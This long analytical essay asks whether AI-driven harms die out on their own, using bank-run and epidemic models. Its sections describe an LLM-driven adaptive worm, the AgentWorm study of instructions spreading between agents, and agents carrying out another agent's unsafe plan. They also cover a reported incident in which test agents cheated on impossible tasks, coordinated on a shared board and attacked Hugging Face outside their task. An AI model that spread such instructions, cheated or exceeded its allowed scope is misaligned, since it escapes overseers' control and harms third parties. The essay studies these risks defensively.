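Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in worse shape than most of the money market funds. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's leaders for failing to manage these risks and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday and asked for about $100 billion more for Friday morning, which together made up more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday.

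The run on SVB ended after about two days because the bank no longer existed, not because anyone rescued it. On Sunday 12 March, the government promised that all of SVB's depositors, insured or not, would have their money on Monday. It made the same promise to depositors at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans on generous terms. These measures were meant to keep depositors at other banks from running, and most of them didn't. But the promise formally covered only SVB and Signature, so customers of similar banks had to guess whether the government would protect them too. First Republic Bank kept losing deposits and failed on 1 May.

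The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, first estimated that it would lose about $20 billion by protecting SVB's depositors. One would expect a loss when a bank is insolvent as well as short of cash.

### The American bank failures of 1930–33

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, the closest example of what panics do without a backstop. The Federal Reserve existed by then and could have lent freely, but Diamond and Dybvig say that it "misused its discretion" and lent little to banks in trouble. The Fed's mere existence may also have made things worse. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *How Banking Panics Worked Before the Fed*, Ben Bernanke, later the Fed's chairman, describes how clearinghouses used to suspend payments during a panic while the stronger banks worked out which of the others were sound. The economists Milton Friedman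 and Anna Schwartz argued that the new central bank discouraged this practice without replacing it with anything as effective.

A run burned out when the bank closed, because its depositors could no longer withdraw. But the closure gave depositors at other banks a reason to worry, and panics kept returning for more than two years.

The damage went well beyond the lost savings. A bank that needs cash quickly calls in its loans, and the borrowers have to stop whatever the loans were paying for. Diamond and Dybvig think this caused much of the economic harm of the Great Depression, while Friedman and Schwartz put more weight on the fall in the money supply. Rescuers did eventually act in 1907, but industrial output still fell by 17% the following year, according to Moen and Tallman.

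The panics ended in March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week. The government then reopened the banks it judged sound, and many people brought their cash back. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934. Since then, serious American runs have mostly involved uninsured money, as in 2008 and 2023.

Premise 1, that panics end by themselves, therefore poorly describes the panics people usually mean when they make this comparison. Those panics ended because someone lent money, guaranteed deposits or closed the banks. A run that does end by itself destroys the bank first, and nobody should want AI-driven harms to end in a similar way.

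### Frightened depositors and profit-seeking attackers

The 75 patient depositors in Diamond's example would rather wait for $1.81 than run and get $1.28 at best. The guarantee works because they already prefer to wait, and it makes waiting safe.

People who make money from voice-cloning fraud or malware would rather keep going. Promising to reimburse every victim would protect people's savings, but it would not reduce what fraudsters take. There is also no calm equilibrium to return to. Depositors can stop withdrawing once they learn that others have stopped, but a fraudster who learns that others have given up has, if anything, more reason to continue, since there is less competition for the same victims. And a worm that spreads without supervision can continue even if its author later wants it to stop.

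Some AI-driven harms could still work through fear. A fabricated video of a bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses might start a run even if many depositors recognised it as fake, for the same reason that Diamond's newspaper story could. A guarantee could stop that run, but whoever made the video could still try another bank the next day.

The contrast is about motives, and it only partly matches the difference between finance and crime. Depositors at an insolvent bank gain from withdrawing whatever the others do, much as a fraudster gains from making another call. A guarantee stops depositors only because it makes staying worth more to them than withdrawing. Paying fraudsters to stop would attract more fraudsters, so deterring attackers requires making attacks less profitable.

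Some older remedies for panics work like this. Bagehot's high interest rate makes it expensive to borrow cash one doesn't need. Suspending withdrawals stops even a depositor who is determined to get out, just as freezing a stolen payment stops a thief who hasn't yet collected it. The fear of prison might deter some attackers without many arrests, much as a guarantee that people believe can work without being paid out, but it probably does little to deter people who attack anonymously from another country.

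Even so, unlike calming a panic, changing an attacker's payoff takes continuing effort. The Treasury let its guarantee of money market funds expire on 18 September 2009, after investors' confidence had returned, and no new run followed. By contrast, if a bank switched off its fraud filters after a quiet year, fraud against its customers would become profitable again.

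## AI that copies itself: worms and spreading agent behaviour

Because computer worms spread so much like diseases, researchers have applied epidemic models to them and to computer viruses since the early 1990s.

### When an ordinary worm dies out

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published one of the first of these models in 1991. In their model, an infected machine infects each of its neighbours at some rate until its owner cleans it, after which it can be infected again. This is the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model on a network, in which an epidemic can occur only if R0, the average number of machines an infected machine infects when all others are susceptible, is above 1. Antivirus software could therefore prevent an epidemic without catching every infection.

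The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that the threshold can be far lower when some machines have many more connections than others. A hub with hundreds of connections catches an infection easily and then passes it to many others, so its connections count twice. In their model, an infection persists if

b/γ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Here b is the rate of infection along a single connection, γ is the rate at which owners clean machines, k is a machine's number of connections, and the brackets mean an average over all machines. If 1,000 machines have eight connections each, the threshold is 1/8, or 0.125. If 990 of them have four connections each and the other ten have 400 each, the average is still about eight, but the threshold drops to 0.005. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many connections, the threshold falls toward zero as the network grows.

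A weak infection persists in this model only at a very low level, so the danger is smaller than it sounds. Hubs also do little to spread a worm that picks addresses at random, since it doesn't follow existing connections. Hubs are a good place to start defending a network. If the ten hubs in the example become immune, no remaining machine has more than four connections, and the threshold rises to at least 0.25, about 50 times its earlier value.

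### Patching and the machines nobody cleans

Patches can stop a worm from spreading only if owners install them, and owners often do so late. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms both caused global disruption in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had existed for months.

The Conficker worm persisted for years on machines that nobody cleaned. It began spreading in late 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and a group of companies and researchers soon cut the attackers off from most of the infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that six years later, the attackers had abandoned Conficker, but nearly a million machines still had it. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these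 had no visible effect on the infection rate. The infections seemed to be disappearing even more slowly than people were replacing their old Windows XP machines.

Conficker persisted even though a free patch existed from the start. An infection could last for years on a machine whose owner never noticed it, and a longer infectious period makes burnout less likely. By 2015 Conficker was endemic but fairly harmless, because infected machines do much less damage once no one controls them.

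### A worm that looks for another way in

Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in each machine and decide how to exploit them. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one deliberate weakness, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times, always starting from a single copy.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

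The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, so no AI company could have cut it off. In the main runs, however, all the copies used a pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up the model on a captured machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore demonstrate the parts of a self-sustaining outbreak, but not yet a complete one running on captured machines.

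About 44% of the attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and new copies of the worm kept trying machines that earlier copies had failed to capture. If every attempt had the same chance of success, five attempts on each machine would have captured about 94% of them. But about ten machines were still uncaptured at the end of the week, some after many attempts. The worm slowed down as it ran out of easy targets, which is a limited form of exhaustion.

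The spread was also slow at first. Epidemics normally start exponentially, but the number of infected machines initially grew in roughly a straight line and took about five days to reach half the network. Sharing processors may have slowed the copies down, or perhaps the easiest machines were infected first. Five days is much more time than defenders had against WannaCry, though Guan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models become faster and cheaper to run.

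We can't tell from the experiment whether such a worm would persist, because nobody cleaned any machines. With a recovery rate (γ) of zero, an infected machine stays infectious indefinitely, and R0 = β/γ has no finite value. Under those conditions, any worm that can spread at all will keep spreading until it runs out of machines it can infect. The network also had no antivirus software or active firewall, every machine could reach every other, and all of them were vulnerable. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

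### How much patching an adaptive worm requires

To see how much a worm like this weakens patching, suppose that each machine has several weaknesses and that its owner has a 90% chance of fixing each one, independently of the rest. The machine is immune only if the owner fixes them all. For a worm with R0 = 2.5 that can use any weakness that remains, this gives:

| Weaknesses per machine | Machines with none left | R |
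|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.63 |

Fixing 90% of weaknesses easily stops an ordinary worm but not one with ten ways in. To get R below 1 in the last row, owners would have to fix just over 95%, which is a harder version of the same problem.

The table is too pessimistic because it treats fixes as independent. Some owners fix nearly everything while others fix almost nothing, so more machines would have no weakness left than the table shows. The worm also can't use every weakness it finds. But many weaknesses, such as a default password that nobody changed, have no patch. Guan and colleagues found that their worm did about as well against general weaknesses like these (a 55% success rate, averaged over machines) as against specific published software flaws (52%).

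New flaws also keep appearing. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended, and let the worm read public information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A fully patched machine can therefore become susceptible again when somebody publishes a new flaw, until its owner installs the next patch. This looks like the SIRS model, in which immunity fades, except that owners can renew immunity by patching.

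So an adaptive worm weakens the third condition for burnout, that immunity lasts, but doesn't eliminate it. The same abilities could also help defenders find and fix weaknesses before a worm arrives.

### Defenders that spread too

Patching protects one machine at a time. *Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (Paarporn and Xu, 2023) models a defence that works through the network, as a worm does. Some machines are active defenders, which, while uninfected, clean up any infected machine they contact. The other machines rely on ordinary antivirus software. No machine gains lasting immunity, so without active defenders this is the SIS model.

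If a share x of the machines are active defenders, and they clean up other machines at the rate βa, the infection dies out when

R0 ≤ 1 + βa x/γ

If R0 is 2.5 and defenders clean machines as fast as the worm infects them, 60% of machines must be defenders to eliminate the worm. If defenders clean twice as fast, 30% is enough. With 30% defenders at the slower speed, the worm persists, but the infected share settles at 43% instead of the 60% it would reach without defenders.

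Paarporn and Xu prove that the final outcome doesn't depend on how many machines are infected when the defence begins. This matters for premise 3 because it means a harm can die out without leaving immunity behind. But the result is purely theoretical and assumes that every machine is equally likely to meet every other. A company could install such defenders on its own network, but using them across the internet would mean entering strangers' computers.

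### AgentWorm and the 95% figure

Some worms would spread between AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users and can use files, programs and messaging accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents, has more than 40,000 active copies. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions that an infected agent passes on to the agents it talks to. In 2,250 trials with five language models on a private test network, 63% of attempted infections succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant.

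Zhang and colleagues then used an SIS model to estimate what would happen among 40,000 agents. They did not release the worm on real ones. Cleaning an agent removes the instructions but leaves it just as susceptible as before, so the infected share settles at

i* = 1 − γc/βc

where βc = ln(1 + k × a) and γc = −ln(1 − c). In these formulas, k is the number of other agents each agent talks to in a cycle, a is the chance that one such contact infects a susceptible agent, and c is the share of infections that operators clear per cycle. The logarithms convert growth and cleaning per cycle into continuous rates.

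They assume that k is 5. If operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, the formula gives 95% infected for the most resistant model and 97% for the least. If operators clear half of all infections every cycle, which is the most favourable case Zhang and colleagues consider for that number of contacts, the range is 37–58%. These figures are correct given the formula. Adding two lower success rates shows how much they depend on the inputs:

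| Chance of infection per contact | Infected with 5% cleared per cycle | Infected with 50% cleared per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 97% | 58% |
| 40% | 95% | 37% |
| 10% | 87% | 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The left-hand column of results barely changes until the success rate is very low. Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to be slower and less successful than those in their tests, because real channels are full of other messages and people might notice something odd. But if operators clear only 5% of infections per cycle, the success rate would have to fall to about 1% before the outbreak died out. The strongest written warnings that Zhang and colleagues tested in an agent's instructions reduced it only from 65% to 37%.

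Cleaning matters much more. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives zero infections if operators clear more than 67% of them per cycle for the most resistant model, or 81% for the least resistant. This doesn't support their conclusion that cleaning can't prevent a large outbreak by itself, however often operators do it.

That result depends on timing, however. The formula spreads infection and cleaning evenly over the cycle, so operators clean some agents before those agents have talked to all their contacts. If every newly infected agent instead completes a full round of five conversations first, it infects two to four others early in the outbreak, and cases grow even if operators clean every agent after its round. With half of infections cleared, recalculating the model in separate rounds raises the endemic level to about 60–66%, while the 95% figure hardly changes. As with SARS, finding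 cases before most of the transmission has happened matters more than how many cases are eventually found.

### Contacts, copying errors and isolation

Zhang and colleagues' model assumes, without measurements, that each agent has five contacts per cycle. If each has only one, and operators clear half of infections, the model predicts that the outbreak dies out. Real agents may also contact the same few others repeatedly, in which case an infected agent soon runs out of new ones to infect.

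Shared channels could raise R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published laboratory success rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents use the leading model that best resists such attacks. With ten readers, R is above 1 if more than one in ten accepts the malicious instructions and passes them on. This is only a calculation, and nobody observed an outbreak.

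The SIS model also leaves out that AgentWorm's instructions get vaguer each time an agent passes them on in its own words. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five infections. Chains that relied on retelling averaged 3.0 infections, while those in which each agent fetched an identical copy from a fixed source averaged 4.1 or 4.8. An infection that becomes less contagious as it spreads could die out while most agents are still susceptible, but this does not apply to the versions that copy themselves exactly.

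Isolation worked best. OpenClaw has a setting that confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment, so the worm's changes disappear when the session ends. No infections took hold in the tests with this setting on. The setting is effectively a vaccine. By the same formula, 95–97% of agents would need it to stop the worm from spreading if operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, or 37–58% if they clear half.

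None of the 50 real configurations that Zhang and colleagues found online, 36 backups and 14 active deployments, had this setting turned on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but it seems unlikely that 95% of users would turn it on themselves. The developers could turn it on for everyone by making it the default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. So the SIS model describes these agents as their owners currently run them, but a software update could change how they run much faster than Conficker's victims replaced their computers.

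### Following another agent's unsafe plan

Bad behaviour might also spread between agents without anyone writing a worm. One agent might take a forbidden shortcut, and another might read about it and do the same. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent (2026), distinguishes between inventing such a plan and following one. If inventing is rare but following is common, a single lapse could spread widely among agents that almost always behave well on their own.

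To test the second half of this idea, they built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated office and technical tasks. Each agent faced every task in three versions. It received a normal request, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of unfinished work in which the harmful action was the next step, with the instruction to continue. The table shows how often each model then carried out the harmful action:

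| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Every model did more harm when it inherited the plan than when someone asked for the same thing. For Qwen the difference was one task out of 20, which could easily be chance. For the deepseek model it was nine tasks, and no task showed the opposite effect. A plan that broke off early had much less influence. The deepseek model did no harm in 60 trials with incomplete records, though it often did nothing useful either.

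These results do not show that unsafe behaviour can sustain its own spread, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each task once per version and produced the unsafe records with a model modified to refuse less. They also placed each record directly in the next agent's history, whereas a real agent would have to find it or receive it from another. They did not measure whether an agent that followed the plan would pass it on. If R is the number of agents that one affected agent reaches, times the share that follow and retransmit the plan, then the 40–95% in the last column is at most an estimate of that share.

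Even the low figures for normal tasks are uncertain. With no harmful actions in 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Even a tiny rate could matter. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of inventing a harmful shortcut on each task, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 tasks.

On the first factor, Wu and colleagues looked at how developers keep agents apart during tests. One widely used setup let supposedly separate runs pass information to each other by default, while another blocked this. They demonstrated the connection themselves, without any agents, so their result shows that contact was possible but not how often it happens.

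### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research, describes what happened.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but some had tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. That evening, one of them set up a message board in a storage system the agents shared. More than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack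 was outside their task.

Parts of this look like contagion. Agents learned about the cheating projects from other agents, took them up and passed them on. One agent also acted as a hub, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that came from it, directly or through others.

But agents can act alike without influencing each other. In a market that Wang and Saxena simulated, a single fake headline made 400 trading agents sell at once and crashed the price in every run. The agents were all reacting to the same headline, like people who fall ill after drinking from the same well. The agents that found OpenAI's message board also had a lot in common, including a reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to estimate how many would have cheated in similar ways without the board, so their figures don't give a value for R.

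The 1,200 agents that joined were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched. Participation rose as OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July, peaked on 11 July, and fell after many runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why those runs stopped. The decline was probably not burnout, because there is no sign that the agents became less inclined to participate or that the board ran short of potential recruits.

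The incident does show how shared storage could undermine the fourth condition, that the agent of infection disappears with its last host. Each AI agent lasted only as long as its run, but its messages stayed on the board, where later agents could read them. If OpenAI had launched another batch of agents with access to the same storage, they might have resumed the cheating without having to reinvent it.

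However, OpenAI controlled the supply of new agents in this incident, and the agents did not spread by launching copies of themselves. A company can end an outbreak like that by stopping the runs and clearing the storage, but the owner of a network infected with Guan and colleagues' worm would have to find every copy. None of the studies described here observed an AI worm spreading on its own outside a laboratory.

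## Models and tools that survive withdrawal

When a company closes someone's chatbot account, that person immediately loses access to the model because it runs on the company's computers. The company can also filter users' requests or switch the model off for everyone. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Removing the weights from the page where they first appeared only stops new downloads from that page.

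Open weights therefore fail to meet the fourth condition for burnout, that the agent disappears with its last host. Continued harm depends on whether people keep using the tool, or something like it, after its maker withdraws it.

Withdrawal can work when a tool is hosted. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X were replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the women. Access was limited to paying users from 9 January, and new safeguards against undressing followed on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 428,000 posts between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying.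 Fading publicity probably explains some of the fall. Images from December were still on X in late March.

### DeepNude and the sites that followed it

DeepNude was a downloadable program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its developers withdrew it in June 2019, within 24 hours of a critical article by the news site Motherboard. People had already downloaded it more than 500,000 times, according to *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*. The developers offered refunds and asked owners not to share their copies, but the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* noted that existing copies would still work. In July, Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site. Even if people had deleted 99.99% of those 500,000 copies, 50 would have remained, and anyone with one of them could have made more.

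The surviving copies of DeepNude probably matter little today. Most current "nudify" services use newer general-purpose image models instead of its code. They are also much easier to use, since customers upload a photograph to a website, and a result can cost as little as $1.

In 2023 the research company Graphika found 34 providers of such images, with 24 million unique visitors in a single month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The two searches covered different kinds of site, so the increase of about two-thirds in visitors is not a reliable measure of growth. The later search included face-swapping and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards against this use, even if they were made for other purposes.

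A narrower count gives a much smaller total. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the leading nudify sites it tracks. The ten biggest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold so quickly, so the two lists must differ a lot.

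Indicator's figures are better evidence of the trend because they compare the same kind of site over time. Visits were 4% higher in October than six months earlier, and traffic to one of the best-known sites had more than doubled. Demand showed no sign of running out six years after DeepNude's withdrawal.

### What the Take It Down Act can reach

In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Neither rule requires a model to be withdrawn, but removing an image quickly can limit the damage even if the tool that made it is still available.

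US authorities have begun to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an American group that campaigned for the law, reports the first two website seizures and the first conviction. The convicted man had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so closing any one of them would hardly have stopped him. The Federal Trade Commission also warned 12 nudify websites that they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

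It is too early to say whether the Act has reduced the use of these tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's traffic data end in March 2026, two months before the duties on platforms began. The criminal penalties took effect in May 2025, and the 4% rise that Indicator found covers roughly the six months around that date. So the penalties did not visibly reduce traffic, although it might have grown faster without them.

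The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer found them. The new duties may explain the change, given the timing, but both companies already had rules against such apps, and campaigners had been complaining about them for some time.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Researchers at Stanford University called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway removed it from the model-hosting site Hugging Face on 29 August 2024 and described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained (ABC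 News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*).

Someone put the same file back on the site that day. According to Hugging Face data, an archive copy was created on 29 August. Comfy-Org's page for this copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as "hash-identical" to Runway's file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean the file has not changed. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical reasons such as testing older software. Another group uploaded a community copy, which became the main replacement.

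Old snapshots of the site give some idea of what happened to demand. Hugging Face showed 5.41 million downloads for Runway's page shortly before the removal. For the community copy, Hugging Face showed 3.77 million the following April, and Hugging Face showed 2.36 million in November:

| Snapshot | Page | Downloads shown | Change since previous snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | 5.41 million | |
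| April 2025 | Community copy | 3.77 million | −30% |
| November 2025 | Community copy | 2.36 million | −37% |

The snapshots do not include the period the numbers cover, but it appears to be a month. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of the model at around the time of the second snapshot.

Downloads fell faster after April 2025, while the community copy stayed online, than they had over the period that included the removal. So the model's age seems to have reduced demand at least as much as Runway's decision did. Some users may have moved to other copies, which the table leaves out. The archive copy had about 673,000 downloads by August 2025, if that is what an unlabelled column in the data shows. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, because most uses of an image generator are harmless, software may fetch the same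 file many times, and someone who already has the file doesn't need to download it again. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was still online in August 2026, two years after the removal.

By then Runway could not take back the original file or the versions people had adapted from it. People can adapt an open model to produce a particular person's likeness with as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of computing. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 of these variants available to the public, based on Stable Diffusion and other models, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted identifiable women. Most of the variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which later banned them under pressure from payment processors. Civitai users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting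 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. These models had moved to another site, but fewer may be public overall, since 5,000 is about a seventh of what Hawkins and colleagues had counted. We don't know how many of the rest people kept privately.

### WormGPT became a brand

WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that would help write malicious code and fraudulent emails, appeared on a hacking forum in June 2023 (Simonovich, *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, 2025). Its creator had built it on GPT-J, an older open-weight model (TechRepublic, *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, 2025). The service closed that August, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified one of the people behind it.

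Two new tools called "WormGPT" appeared, one in October 2024 and another in February 2025, but they shared little with the original besides the name. Simonovich traced them to two much newer models, Grok and Mixtral. xAI can close the accounts of people who misuse Grok through its service, but Mixtral has open weights, so its developer has no equivalent way to stop someone who runs a copy.

There is little evidence that these services do much damage. The October version had about 7,500 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram (Information Security Buzz), and some of them may only have been curious. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market in which many short-lived products have given way to a few that last. Trend Micro sells security software, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious. But even by its account, most of the tools disappeared, as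 one would expect if they had to compete for customers.

### What police takedowns achieve

Unlike these three histories, police action against DDoS-for-hire services has a proper before-and-after measurement of the harm. These services, also called booters, let customers flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic to knock it offline, for as little as a few dollars a month. They don't depend on AI, but like nudify sites, they sell cheap access to an abusive tool through websites that the owner can easily replace.

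In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of booter site seizures by American, British and Dutch police. The researchers ran the page that visitors to the seized addresses landed on, so they could count those visitors directly. They used Similarweb's estimates to measure traffic to other booters and four separate datasets to measure attacks.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
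|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% lower, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

Almost half of the services that police took down in the first wave never came back, and those that did had 80–90% less traffic than before. But the total number of attacks soon recovered. New and smaller services seem to have filled the gap, and the two biggest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters themselves reported, survived both waves.

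The six weeks may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) that an earlier operation, against 15 booter sites in December 2018, also had only a temporary effect on attack traffic.

All 11 services in the second wave returned, and nine had already recovered from the first. The police had perhaps already driven out the operators who were easiest to discourage. Enforcement would then have had few easy targets left, much like the worm that slowed down once it had infected the easy machines.

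A cheaper measure had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks these services sell were illegal. Vu and colleagues write that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertising stopped.

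There are signs of a more lasting change in attitudes. Users of a large hacking forum used to say that booters were legal or that the police ignored them, but by 2023 they rarely said so. If this change puts off newcomers, it could reduce attacks too slowly for a study covering only a few months after each wave to detect. But police seized another 27 booters in December 2024.

### Emotet's ten-month absence

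Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. It infected machines through spam emails, and its operators sold other gangs access to those machines. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the botnet's infrastructure and arrested two people. On 25 April, German police used Emotet's own systems to uninstall it from infected machines (HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021)).

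This removal was far more thorough than seizing a website. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports no new Emotet activity until 15 November, apart from some leftover emails in the first few weeks. Emotet then came back through TrickBot, a different botnet, which began installing it on machines TrickBot already controlled. A security group quoted by CISO MAG said that Emotet's active control servers increased from eight to 14 within a day.

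Emotet had nearly vanished from the world's computers, but its code had survived and so had criminals who wanted to use it. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attribute Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware gang. The fourth condition failed here because cleaning the infected machines did not remove the people who could infect them again. Still, the operation suppressed Emotet for ten months, compared with six weeks at most for the booters, and spared many victims.

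### Ageing, choke points and friction

The argument against worrying too much about surviving tools is that few people bother with them. Software gets old, and most people who would misuse a website on impulse won't install an image model at home. On this view, withdrawal works if it makes the tool inconvenient, even if some copies survive.

Some of the evidence supports this. After the first booter seizures, three-quarters of the IP addresses that reached the researchers' page had visited only one seized site, so those visitors may not have known where else to go. For the ten biggest nudify sites, about 47% of visits came through search engines, links on other websites, advertisements or social media. Other companies control those routes and could close many of them. Most of the remaining visits were direct, from people who already had the site's address.

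Nudify sites also depend on a few suppliers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that about three-quarters of the 181 sites relied on either Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages. Many of the sites also had the same owners. The suppliers could disrupt most of the market at once by refusing to serve these sites, but the operators could quickly move to other suppliers. Booter operators seem to have begun switching suppliers already. Namecheap had registered 82% of the addresses that police seized in the first wave and 54% of those in the second, although the second wave included only 13 addresses.

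Payments are a similar choke point. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue fell considerably, and they switched to cryptocurrency. Some nudify sites already get around this problem by showing customers a familiar card payment page and converting the money to cryptocurrency behind it. Cutting off ordinary card payments would still lose these sites some customers, though probably fewer than it would have before they made this change.

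Nudify sites have faced little friction so far, so it is too early to conclude from their current traffic that friction doesn't work. On 1 April 2026, people in the UK could open 163 of the 181 sites, and only two of those verified that visitors were adults, even though British law had required pornographic sites to do so since July 2025. The booter studies suggest that friction has to be continuous, because people who still want the tool keep looking for a way around it, and newcomers arrive who never saw the last warning.

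### Why each release raises what cannot be recalled

Ageing alone seems to have reduced downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the objection that old models fall out of use has some merit. But people usually abandon an old model because they have found a better one. If the better one also has open weights, the amount of abuse that nobody can stop by withdrawing a model may rise even as use of the old model falls.

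In August 2024, the same month Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, Black Forest Labs released a newer open image generator called Flux. Hawkins and colleagues found that people began making deepfake variants faster after its release. By early 2025, Flux's most popular version had more than a million downloads a month. Someone tracking only the old model would have seen its numbers fall and missed this.

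For language models, researchers have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, for two models. Write C(t) for what the best closed model can do at time t, and L for the lag. The best open model can then do roughly

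O(t) = C(t − L)

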